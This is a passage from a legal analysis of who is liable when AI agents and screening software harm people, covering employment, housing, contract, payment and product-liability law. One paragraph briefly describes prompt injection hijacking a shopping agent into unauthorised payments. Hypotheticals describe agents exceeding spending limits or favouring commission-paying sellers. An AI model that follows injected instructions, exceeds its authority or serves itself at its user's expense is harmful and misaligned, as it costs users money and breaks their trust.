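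Some of this is persuasive, since a feature that was switched off cannot have rejected anyone. But an applicant who receives only a rejection email cannot tell which features were on. If agency depends on how each recruiter used the software, applicants may have a valid legal theory that is too expensive to prove over one lost job. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that courts look more closely at whether claims belong together after the parties have exchanged evidence, so the plaintiffs' success in 2025 is weak evidence of how the court will rule on this motion.

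### An agent its principal cannot inspect

Agency law requires the principal to have some control over the agent, but Workday's customers cannot see its decision rules or supervise them as they run. Chang responds that control means the *right* to control, even if the principal rarely uses it. An employer can cancel the contract, disable or reconfigure features, audit the results and overrule a rejection. This definition also avoids the perverse incentive Kolt identified, since an employer cannot end the agency relationship just by neglecting to supervise.

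If the power to cancel a contract counts as control, the requirement excludes very little, because a business can cancel its contract with nearly any supplier. It then matters more whether the employer handed over a decision, which is where Chang draws the line. A company that supplies a candidate database without scoring anyone is not an agent, but a company whose software recommends candidates is one if recruiters almost never depart from the recommendations.

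The test is sensible, but it probably covers only the company that sells the hiring product. Chang excludes the publisher of an openly released model that an employer runs itself, because the employer has delegated nothing to the publisher. A laboratory that serves its model over an API is a harder case, because it processes every application but the employer may not know the laboratory is involved.

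California's employment rules have included a broad version of the agency theory since October 2025. They define an agent as anyone who acts on an employer's behalf, "directly or indirectly", to exercise a function the employer traditionally exercised, including through an automated decision system. The definition does not mention control. "Indirectly" could cover a start-up whose AI screening agent reaches employers through another company's platform, although the start-up could argue that it acts on the platform's behalf.

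The agreement between Lin, California's regulators and Mobley's lawyers is weaker evidence for the theory than Chang suggests, because the lawyers drafted their complaint to win before Lin and are hardly an independent source. *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* is a better precedent. California's Supreme Court held in that 2023 case that a business acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable under the state's discrimination law. The defendant was a medical company that examined job candidates, so the principle did not depend on AI.

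The California rules also require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years and make anti-bias testing relevant to a claim or defence. A vendor that wants credit for its testing would probably have to give up privilege over the results it relies on. This usefully encourages disclosure, but it does not help applicants if the vendor discloses nothing.

### The same screening company in two housing cases

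In April 2016 Carmen Arroyo asked to move to a larger flat in her Connecticut building so that her son Mikhail, who had suffered a brain injury, could live with her. The property manager, WinnResidential, screened him with CrimSAFE, a criminal-records product from CoreLogic. CrimSAFE returned "Record(s) Found", and WinnResidential refused him. The on-site staff could not see the record because WinnResidential had configured the software to hide it from them. They told Arroyo to get the report from the screening company, according to the trial decision in *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2023).

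CoreLogic first asked for a power of attorney, which Mikhail lacked the capacity to give. It later agreed to accept proof that Arroyo was his legal conservator, but her copies did not show the required seal. WinnResidential told a state commission that it did not know the facts behind the criminal record findings because it trusted CoreLogic's reports. Arroyo eventually learned from WinnResidential that the record was a pending shoplifting charge, and she got it dismissed. Fourteen months after the refusal, Mikhail moved in.

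After a trial, a district judge ruled that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to CoreLogic, a tenant-screening vendor, because the landlord made the decisions. In *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (February 2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected that reasoning but upheld the result. It held that the Act excludes no class of defendant, so a screening vendor can be liable. But a plaintiff must show that the vendor proximately caused the landlord's refusal, meaning that the harm followed at the first step after the vendor's conduct and was not merely foreseeable.

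WinnResidential's choices came between CoreLogic's product and the refusal. It decided which offences counted, how far back to look, who could read the full report, and whether to refuse. Arroyo replied that CoreLogic could have stopped offering old records and charges without convictions, but the court answered that federal law allowed CoreLogic to report them. She also invoked the "cat's paw" doctrine, which applies when a biased subordinate causes a dismissal that a manager merely approves. The court found no such manipulation, because the screening policy was WinnResidential's own. It also reversed the trial judge's award of $1,000 plus punitive damages for obstructing Arroyo's access to the file, because she had never supplied a valid certificate.

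SafeRent is the same screening company under a new name, but the case against it concerned a different product. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, had a public housing voucher that covered about 69% of her rent. The SafeRent Score, which ran from 200 to 800, was based on credit history and other data but not on the value of vouchers. A property manager rejected her because of a low score and told her it did not accept appeals and could not override the screening. She says she ended up in a worse flat that cost $200 more a month.

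SafeRent, too, argued that landlords make the decisions. In *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, Judge Angel Kelley (2023) allowed the federal claim to proceed because the complaint plausibly alleged that SafeRent effectively controlled the outcome. Landlords chose a minimum score but could not change the formula and did not know how it worked. The Massachusetts statute lists the kinds of party it covers, but Kelley let the state discrimination claims continue because the statute also prohibits helping someone else to discriminate.

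The case settled for $2.275 million with no admission of liability, and Kelley approved the settlement in November 2024. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) keeps the court in charge of enforcing the agreement for five years after SafeRent makes the promised changes. SafeRent must stop providing scores for voucher holders, or accept-or-decline recommendations based on those scores, and its customers must certify that an applicant does not hold a voucher before requesting a score (Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024)).

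CoreLogic won after a trial, while SafeRent lost an early motion and then settled, so neither case produced a lasting finding that a screening vendor had discriminated. Both rulings could be right, because WinnResidential wrote its own criteria, while SafeRent's customers bought a formula they could not see. But SafeRent's customers also set a threshold and issued the refusal. A vendor could now cite the Second Circuit to argue that those steps break the chain of causation, although a court in Massachusetts would not have to follow that decision.

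The Second Circuit's reasoning also gives vendors an incentive to offer more settings and remind landlords that the decision is theirs. WinnResidential had many settings and a message telling it to verify the records, but reversing the refusal still took more than a year.

An AI agent that sends refusals itself weakens this defence. No human at the landlord or the letting contractor exercises any discretion after the leasing agent decides, so the start-up is closer to the harm than CoreLogic was. The start-up could still point to the letting criteria that the contractor entered. The income-checking firm is one step further from the harm, much like CoreLogic, except that CoreLogic's information was accurate. Under housing law, this helps the applicant only if she can connect the mismatch to a protected characteristic, for example by showing that matching on names misidentifies some ethnic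 groups more often.

### Credit-reporting law and the Eightfold suit

The applicant might do better under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which does not require proof of discrimination. A consumer reporting agency must follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy" and must investigate disputed information, normally within thirty days. A landlord who refuses a tenant because of a report must tell the tenant which agency supplied it. If the income-checking firm assembles or evaluates people's data and sells the results to landlords, it is probably a consumer reporting agency. American law may then put a duty directly on the tool supplier, which the EU AI Act reaches mainly through a contract.

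Courts have applied the Fair Credit Reporting Act to a similar error. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had compared first and last names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers, and flagged innocent people whose names matched. The US Supreme Court let them sue over the inaccurate reports only if the bureau had sent those reports to other businesses.

In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in a California state court in January 2026, the plaintiffs argue that Eightfold, which sells software that evaluates job candidates, is a consumer reporting agency under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act. They also argue that it broke a similar California statute. If they are right, employers would need an applicant's written permission before obtaining an Eightfold report and would have to give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. Applicants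 could then dispute mistakes while the job was still open.

Chang thinks the plaintiffs chose a credit-reporting claim because Eightfold only recommends candidates to a human recruiter, which makes it harder to call Eightfold the employer's agent. The claim avoids that question because a company can be a reporting agency without making the final decision. But the plaintiffs must show that Eightfold assembles or evaluates information to supply reports to others, and a vendor can respond that it only gives employers software for processing their own applicants' data. Whether that defense succeeds may depend on how much information the vendor adds from other sources. So far, these are claims in a complaint, not findings against Eightfold.

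A win would also not address discrimination. Employers can still use accurate reports in hiring practices that exclude older workers, and receiving a copy of the report would not help those workers much.

### Workers behind a platform and a subcontractor

Intermediaries also complicate employment after hiring. A food-delivery courier may work through a platform's app but have a contract with a small fleet company, which can blame the app when the courier's shifts disappear. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, treats the fleet company as an intermediary, a term that includes any subcontractor between the platform and the worker.

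Article 3 of the Directive requires that workers with a contract through an intermediary have the same level of protection as those who deal with the platform directly. Member states must provide suitable ways to achieve this, including, where appropriate, joint and several liability, which lets the worker recover the whole sum from either company. The Directive also presumes that a platform worker is an employee when the facts indicate direction and control, unless the platform proves otherwise. Once a worker has established an employment relationship, Article 4 requires national law to identify clearly who owes the employer's duties. This directly addresses disputes over who the employer is, although each state decides how to settle them.

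The rules on automated management are more specific. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must explain significant automated decisions and give written reasons for the most serious ones, such as refusing payment. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. A courier therefore has a way to get a decision corrected, which the rental applicant lacks, and should keep it even when a fleet company is involved.

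Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. A directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company, so a courier in a country that missed the deadline could not enforce Article 3 directly against the platform. National courts must still interpret existing law to match the Directive as far as they can. Remedies also vary by country, because the Directive's phrase "where appropriate" does not oblige every state to make the platform and subcontractor jointly liable.

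### AI agents that hire people

RentAHuman, a marketplace launched in early 2026, lets AI agents find and book people for physical tasks. Suppose a business asks its agent to inspect a shop's window displays across a city. The agent chooses a woman based on her online profile, tells her where to go and what to photograph, and rejects some of her pictures. She works for an afternoon without dealing with a human client.

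| Possible employer | Why it might count | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The AI agent | It selected and instructed her | It is not a legal person |
| The business running the agent | It wanted the work and gave the agent its task | One short job usually looks like independent contracting |
| The marketplace | It makes the hiring possible and may control payment and accounts | It may leave instructions and supervision to its customers |
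| The agent builder or model developer | Its product determines how the agent supervises | It neither commissioned the work nor benefits from it directly |

The business is the best candidate to be her employer. American courts deciding who is an employee look mainly at the right to control how someone works, along with factors such as the length of the relationship and who provides the tools. An agent that sends her a route, watches her location and corrects each photograph has a great deal of control over her work. Lin saw no reason in discrimination law to distinguish delegation to software from delegation to a person. By the same logic, the business should not be able to disown supervision because its software did it. Still, for a single afternoon's work, she is most likely self-employed and has no employer, as she would be if a human had booked her. That result becomes harder to defend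 if agents from many businesses direct her full time, each for an hour or two, and together leave her with little freedom over her work.

The Platform Work Directive could leave a gap when customers' AI agents manage workers hired through a marketplace. A company is a digital labour platform only if it organises individuals' work and uses automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. A marketplace that automatically ranks workers, allocates tasks or suspends accounts probably qualifies. One that only publishes profiles could argue that its customers' AI agents do the organising and monitoring. The customer could argue that it bought a single service and is not a platform. If both arguments succeed, neither is legally the platform, even though software managed the work throughout.

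The agent may also keep a worker from being hired at all by passing over everyone whose profile suggests a certain ethnic background. Title VII does not protect people seeking work as independent contractors. Section 1981, another civil rights law, prohibits racial discrimination in all contracts, but it requires proof of intent. The business may never have seen the profiles, so its intent would be difficult to prove.

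## Agents that buy, contract and act on other companies' platforms

Agency law determines when one person's acts bind another, so it seems the obvious law to apply to an AI agent that places orders and accepts terms. Judge Lin used a version of it to keep Workday in Mobley's lawsuit, but she treated Workday, a company, as the employers' agent, so she did not have to decide whether software can be one. When an AI agent buys something, it may be unclear whether anyone has agreed to the purchase.

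### Why software cannot be a legal agent

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American case law that courts often follow, describes agency as a relationship to which both the principal and the agent must consent.

A hotel's purchasing manager has *actual authority* to place the orders the hotel has told her to place, and to do whatever else she reasonably understands those instructions to include. If the hotel privately caps her orders at $5,000 and she orders $8,000 worth of chairs, she has exceeded that authority. The hotel is probably still bound by the order, because it gave her a title that led the supplier to believe she could buy chairs. This is *apparent authority*, and it depends on what the principal (the hotel) did to create the belief, not on what the agent (the manager) claimed. Even if the order did not bind the hotel, the hotel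 could *ratify* it by knowingly accepting it afterwards, for instance by putting the chairs in the dining room.

Under these rules, an agent must be a person. The Restatement's commentary excludes computer programs, which it treats as instruments of the people who use them. A program cannot consent to a relationship. When a human agent had no authority and the principal escapes the contract, the other party can usually hold the agent liable for implying that the authority existed. A seller who deals with an AI agent cannot do this, because a program cannot be sued.

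### Treating the machine's act as the user's

Electronic-transaction law attributes what a machine does to the person using it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every US state has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" but treats the software as a tool. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms, and a program can also form a contract with a human being. The drafters mostly had in mind software that followed preset rules. In their official comments, they also foresaw programs that could learn and act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent".

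The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 as a template for national legislation. The parties to a contract may agree on how to attribute automated actions. If they have not, the Model Law attributes an action to the person who uses the system to perform it. The other party may not rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

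These rules establish whose act an order was, but they are less helpful when the agent exceeds its instructions. If a user tells an agent to buy a folding bed for under $200 and it orders one for $900, treating the agent as only a tool means that it has no authority to exceed and the user has placed a $900 order. The user could plead mistake, but that defence is weak when the store had no reason to suspect one, and an order at the listed price would not raise suspicion. If a court borrowed the concept of apparent authority instead, it would ask what the user had done to make the store believe the agent could spend $900. The user would have a good defence if the agent had told the store that it was an agent with a $200 limit.

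Section 10 of the Uniform Act lets individuals undo some errors, such as typing 100 instead of 10, if the other side's software gave them no chance to correct the entry. As worded, it covers mistakes an individual makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent, but it does not obviously cover mistakes by the individual's own agent.

### When a company's own software gives the wrong answer

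Courts have found it easier to assign responsibility when companies put software on their own websites. After a grandmother's death in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot said customers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund.

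In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages. It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or from a chatbot, and found that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal did not need a theory of agency, because the chatbot's statement was the airline's own. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, so the case matters mainly because its reasoning is hard to fault.

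A German court applied similar reasoning to Google in June 2026, holding the company liable for the AI summaries that appear above its search results. According to Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, the court rejected the defences that users could check the answers themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly. It called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The ruling goes further than *Moffatt* because Google's summaries drew on other people's websites. Listing those sites points users to what others have written, but rewriting them produces a new statement, which the court treated as Google's. The ruling could have large consequences if other courts agree, though Schneier allows that it may not hold.

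Schneier, a security technologist, concludes from the two cases that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, just as it binds a company to contracts its human representatives sign in its name. This rule works for Air Canada and Google, which each ran their own software under their own name. It is harder to apply to a shopping agent, because the user sets the task while another company runs the model that chooses every click.

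### A purchase with three parties

The user, the agent company and the store each have a different relationship with the other two.

The store will seek its $900 from the user. If the agent worked through the user's account and did not identify itself, the store saw only a customer placing an order. Returning the bed may be simpler for the user than arguing contract theory, since many stores accept returns and EU law gives consumers fourteen days to withdraw from most online purchases. But using the bed for a month would look a lot like ratifying the purchase.

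The user could then seek a remedy from the agent company, either under its terms of service or by claiming that it built the product carelessly. The terms may not help. In a cease-and-desist letter to the AI company Perplexity, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity's terms gave Perplexity broad rights to collect passwords and payment methods while disclaiming responsibility for data security. Amazon was not a neutral reader, but terms like those it described would leave a user with little recourse.

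A store and the company that provides an AI agent may have no contract with each other. If the agent places and cancels thousands of orders, the store may have to rely on its terms with the agent's users, who did not know the agent was doing this.

It may also be unclear whether the agent made a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. The user never named a price, so the agent arguably did as it was told. A human travel agent would have asked about the budget or inferred it from previous trips. The law firm also expects sellers to optimise their pages to influence agents, which will make it hard to tell persuasion from interference. If the seller uses an agent too, section 14 still allows the two programs to form a contract. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an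 AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports that there have been few disputes so far over chains of agents from different vendors.

The parties can easily dispute the agent's role. The agent company can call its product the user's tool, the user can call it the company's service, and the store can say it dealt with neither of them as an agent.

### Loyalty to the user and consideration for the seller

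In *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), computer scientist Mark Riedl and legal scholar Deven Desai compared their fields' ideas of an agent. They found that both fields have worked hard on the problem of incomplete instructions. Lawyers use implied authority, which lets an agent do what the principal would evidently want. Computer scientists work on value alignment, which aims to make a system pursue people's real goals when the stated ones leave something out. But Riedl and Desai argue that computer science has neglected two other central parts of agency law, the agent's loyalty to its principal and its dealings with third parties.

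Loyalty is a separate requirement from obedience. A shopping agent could find a bed for $180, well within its instructions, yet pass over a better one because its seller pays no commission to the agent's maker. A human agent who took a secret commission would breach their duty even if the customer liked the bed.

An AI agent can harm third parties even when it is loyal to its user. Suppose an agent reserves rooms at six hotels with free cancellation, compares them overnight and cancels five. The user is happy with the result, but those five hotels have turned other guests away. Agency law gives third parties some protection, partly through disclosure rules. A human agent who hides the existence of a principal normally becomes a party to the contract and is liable under it. Designers who measure an AI agent only by its user's satisfaction have no reason to build in anything comparable, and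 making the agent better at serving its user could harm the hotels more.

### When the user disputes the payment

A user who cannot return the bed may ask the bank for a refund. American payment law protects people against unauthorised payments, but it was written for cases where a thief or a relative made the payment.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which covers debit cards and transfers from bank accounts, limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorised transfer. The limit is $50 if the consumer promptly reports a lost or stolen card. A transfer does not count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it the card, code or other means of access. The official commentary on Regulation E, which implements the Act, applies this even if that person exceeds the authority given. The bank therefore probably owes nothing for the $900 payment, because either the agent company made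 it with access the user had supplied, or the agent is merely a tool and the user made it.

The exclusion ends once the consumer tells the bank that the other person is no longer authorised. A user who only switches off the agent or cancels the subscription has not told the bank.

The Truth in Lending Act caps a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a man lent his card to a business associate and allowed him to charge up to $500. The associate charged more than $5,000. An Alabama appeals court held that the cap did not apply, because the cardholder had handed over the card voluntarily. The decision is old and comes from one state, but its facts closely resemble those of an agent with a spending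 limit. Cardholders can also dispute a charge for goods they did not accept, so refusing delivery of the bed may work better than arguing about authority.

The law is less clear when a criminal hijacks the agent. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or message, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Regulation E's commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person who made it obtained the means of access by fraud or robbery. But the attacker may never obtain the password, and may instead trick the agent into using the one the user gave it. A bank could therefore argue that the commentary's wording doesn't cover the transfer. A court that considered the rule's purpose would probably still side with the user, since this is theft in the ordinary sense.

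The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks existing rules on unauthorised transactions are only partly analogous to cases where an agent acts autonomously. Biometric Update reports that US Senator Mark Warner has urged the Treasury to develop clearer rules for agents in financial services. Card companies could also voluntarily cover losses from purchases that customers didn't want. When Visa and OpenAI announced a partnership on purchasing agents in 2026, Schneier asked whether Visa would take responsibility for unwanted purchases, and why anyone would trust the system if Visa did not.

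### Whose permission counts

A store may object to an agent even when the user is happy with every purchase. Perplexity's Comet, released in 2025, is a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to shop on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Amazon had told Perplexity before the release that its agents were not welcome. Perplexity released Comet anyway and chose not to send the signal that would have let Amazon detect the agent and block it.

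Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to stay out of Amazon's store. She found strong evidence that the company was entering password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put that order on hold and then set it aside on 4 August. The Act applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) reasoned that the Assistant is a tool, not a person, so the question was whether Perplexity had used it to enter Amazon's computers. He concluded that the user had entered them, with the Assistant's help. Perplexity's servers received screenshots and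 sent instructions but never communicated directly with Amazon's computers. Courts also read ambiguous criminal statutes narrowly, and Smith worried that Amazon's reading could make its own customers accomplices to a federal crime.

The court did not decide whether the user's permission would have been enough, because it found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. Its earlier decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) suggests that it would not have been. In that case, the court held Power Ventures liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though the users had consented. Smith distinguished the case partly because the court had then assumed, without discussion, that Power had accessed Facebook's computers. A company whose agent logs in from the company's own servers might therefore lose where Perplexity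 won. Smith also left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort, the law of civil wrongs.

If the user is the one accessing the store, the user is also the one breaking its rules, and Smith noted that Amazon remains free to regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon has begun to do so, blocking Meta's personal agent, Muse, in September with a pop-up message telling shoppers that an unauthorised agent had violated the conditions they had agreed to. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent uses stored passwords without being able to see them.

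Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents, as quoted in MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). In the latest stage of the case, back in the district court, Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of having misled the appeals judges. Constantin notes that Amazon now relies on contract law rather than hacking law. New evidence about how Comet works could matter a good deal, because the Ninth Circuit limited its decision to the facts before it.

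Amazon's argument for making agents identify themselves is stronger than its argument for a veto over which agents can use its store. A store that knows an agent placed an order can investigate fraud and handle disputed purchases sensibly. A veto would also let Amazon, which launched its own agents in 2025, exclude competitors. Perplexity's difficulty is that requiring identification leads to a veto, because Amazon can block any agent it can recognise.

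### The AI AGENT Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would let platforms identify AI agents but would not give platforms a veto over them. Senator Warner introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051, with no other sponsor listed, and it is before the Senate Commerce Committee. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

Under the June discussion draft, users of platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers could appoint a "custodial user agent" to shop, manage accounts and post on their behalf, on the same terms as the users themselves. Platforms would have to provide an interface for these agents on fair and nondiscriminatory terms. They could charge proportionate fees, set reasonable security standards and refuse an agent that was unregistered or repeatedly facilitated fraud. A platform that refused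 an agent on security grounds would have to give reasons and report the refusal to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could overrule it.

In return, agent providers would have to register with the FTC, which could strike them off for violations. The agents would owe duties resembling those of a fiduciary, someone like a trustee who must put another person's interests first. Senator Warner's office (2026) argues that software with access to people's email, shopping accounts and credit cards has to behave this way. In the draft, an agent must:

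- follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, and not benefit itself at the user's expense
- act with the care and skill of an ordinarily prudent person
- protect the user's data and not use it for advertising or profiling
- keep real-time records that the user can ask to see
- not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's express, specific and revocable permission, and then only to an agent bound by the same duties

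Terms of service could not waive any of these duties. The last one would significantly affect long chains, because a user's agent could no longer recruit strangers without the user noticing. It might also be tiresome if the agent had to stop and ask the user each time it found a useful partner.

The loyalty duty answers half of Riedl and Desai's criticism, but it would be difficult to enforce. Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, points out in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026) that reliable records of why an agent acted do not yet exist. An agent must also guess what its user wants from conflicting preferences about price, quality and ethics, so an honest mistake may look like favouritism. Goodman suggests that Congress could advance auditing technology by demanding it, but doubts the FTC's independence now that the Supreme Court has upheld the president's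 power to dismiss commissioners of such agencies.

The bill would not settle the dispute over the $900 bed. Davis Wright Tremaine finds that the bill does not specify when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an authenticated agent acts without authority. The bill is also written for agents that enter through a separate interface and does not address those that operate the user's own browser, as Comet does. Mandatory access could also give attackers another way into the platforms.

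The draft also places its duties on the custodial user agent, which it defines as software. Providers must take "reasonable measures" to ensure compliance, and the draft attributes violations to them when there is a "pattern or practice". If a provider took reasonable measures and its agent made one disloyal purchase, only the software might be in breach, and nobody can sue it. Making the provider answerable for each violation would close this gap.

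Sellers and other outsiders have less recourse. The U.S. Senate draft would have the FTC set up a complaints procedure for users, large platforms and custodial user agents, but not for hotels left with empty rooms or strangers insulted online by someone's agent.

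## Compensation and criminal liability when several companies' agents cause harm

A person harmed by someone else's AI agent seldom has a contract with any company in the deployment chain, so she usually has to rely on tort law. To win a negligence claim, she must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her harm, and that the law compensates that kind of loss. In a strict product liability claim, she must prove a defect instead of a breach.

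The refused rental applicant would have trouble with the last step because she suffered no physical damage. A second invented example makes the earlier steps easier to follow. A landlord uses company X's agent to run the heating in its buildings and tells it to save money on empty flats. In January, X's agent asks company Y's agent which flats are occupied. Y's agent calls company Z's agent, which reads water meters. One tenant is away for ten days, so Z's agent correctly reports that her flat has used no water. Y's agent concludes that the flat is empty, and X's agent turns off the heating. A pipe freezes and bursts, ruining the tenant's furniture and laptop.

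### A negligence claim against X, Y and Z

The tenant would probably seek compensation from her landlord first, because he owes her duties under the lease. The companies behind the agents matter if the landlord is insolvent or did nothing wrong.

Companies generally owe a duty of reasonable care to people they expose to a foreseeable risk of physical harm. X sold an agent to control heating in people's homes, so it owes the tenant that duty. Z sells meter readings and does not know of X. Z would argue that nobody could foresee a correct reading leading to a flooded flat, and a court might well agree.

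The tenant must then show that a particular company was careless. Z read the meter accurately. Y's estimates are good enough for the utility planners who usually buy them, and its documentation calls them estimates. The tenant's best argument is that X should not have let its agent turn off heating in freezing weather because another company's software estimated that a flat was empty. X could reply that it tested the agent thoroughly and that no test can cover every partner the agent might find. If X did take reasonable care, the tenant's negligence claim against it fails. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties.

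The tenant has to prove that one company's carelessness caused the pipe to burst, but she doesn't know what each of the three agents did. If she knew, causation would present little difficulty, since the pipe would not have burst if any of them had acted differently. Anita Srinivasan, in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, calls it nearly impossible to establish which agent caused a harm without a record of the instructions and data that passed between them. Most multi-agent systems do not keep such a record, and even a complete one may not show whose step was decisive.

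Courts sometimes ease this burden. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, who could not prove whose shot had hit his eye. California's Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that his shot had not caused the injury. Because the rule applied to two hunters who had both been careless, it does not help a tenant who suspects that one of three companies was careless but cannot say which.

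Tort law routinely compensates people for damaged furniture. If the rental applicant has to pay more for another flat, however, that is a pure economic loss, meaning a financial loss that does not result from injury to her or her property. Courts are wary of such claims because one mistake can cost many people money. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court refused to compensate businesses that lost customers when a gas leak emptied a neighbourhood. But in *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), it had allowed a restaurant to sue a builder hired by its landlord for finishing late, partly because the work was meant for that restaurant. The applicant could similarly argue that the income check was specifically about her.

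### When an agent chooses the components

Under strict liability, the tenant would not have to prove carelessness, but American courts have not settled whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app's design to proceed.

If the agents are products, the component-parts doctrine affects who is liable. When a component is built into a dangerous product, its supplier is liable only if the component itself was defective or if the supplier substantially took part in integrating it into a design that proved defective. A company that makes ordinary valves therefore need not investigate every machine that uses them, because the manufacturer that assembles the machine is responsible for the whole.

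Srinivasan argues that this doctrine assumes static components that someone chose in advance. Here, X's own agent chose Y's agent while working, and X never made that decision itself. A court would have to decide whether X is the assembler of a product whose parts it did not specify.

The part of the doctrine that protects suppliers still applies. Y and Z did not help design the heating system, so they are liable only for defects in their own agents. The tenant has a problem only if X is not responsible for the combination either. X probably should be responsible, since it designed how its agent picks partners. A carmaker could hardly avoid liability for bad brakes by letting a purchasing program choose them. Srinivasan's argument is more troubling when X had less to do with the choice, for example if the landlord connected Y's service to the heating system and Y's agent then found Z's.

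### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

European law will soon settle more of these questions. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by the same date. The 1985 Directive still covers earlier products, so no court has applied the new rules yet. The new rules require a claimant to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness.

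The Directive treats software as a product whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud, and it treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Information is not a product, so Z could argue that it supplied only a meter reading. But a digital service counts as a component if a product cannot perform one of its functions without it. The Directive's explanatory recitals give the example of live traffic data in a navigation system. Z's readings might qualify if X's agent could not identify empty flats without them.

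The following parties can be liable:

- the manufacturer of the defective product, including a company that markets it under its own name
- the manufacturer of a defective component that made the product defective, if the integration or connection was within the product manufacturer's control
- anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then markets it or puts it into service
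- for a manufacturer outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative or, if there is neither, the fulfilment company that stores or ships the product
- a distributor, and in some cases an online marketplace, that fails to identify a liable company or its own supplier within a month of the victim's request

The list is long enough that someone should almost always meet the definition, but it suits physical goods better than agents. Software accessed over the internet doesn't pass through a warehouse and may have no importer. If X's agent finds a partner whose maker is outside the EU, the tenant may have to pursue that maker abroad.

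When an agent recruits other agents, its manufacturer's liability for them depends largely on whether they were "within the manufacturer's control". A component is within X's control if X integrates or connects it, or authorises or consents to someone else doing so. According to the recitals, X does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending a brand or failing to prohibit a component. X would argue that supporting a protocol such as A2A falls under this exception. The tenant could reply that X did more than make connections possible, because it built an agent that looks for other agents to connect to. The tenant's reading is better, since only X decided that its agent could recruit partners unsupervised.

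Even if X wins that argument, its own agent may be defective. A court must consider the agent's ability to keep learning after sale and the foreseeable effects on it of other products that customers can be expected to use with it. An agent that turns off heating in January because of another company's guess looks unsafe by that standard, even if the guess was reasonable.

The Directive also makes it easier to prove a claim. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions. The tenant could therefore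 win without reconstructing every message between the agents. But a company can disclose only the evidence it has, and X may have kept no record of what Y's agent reported.

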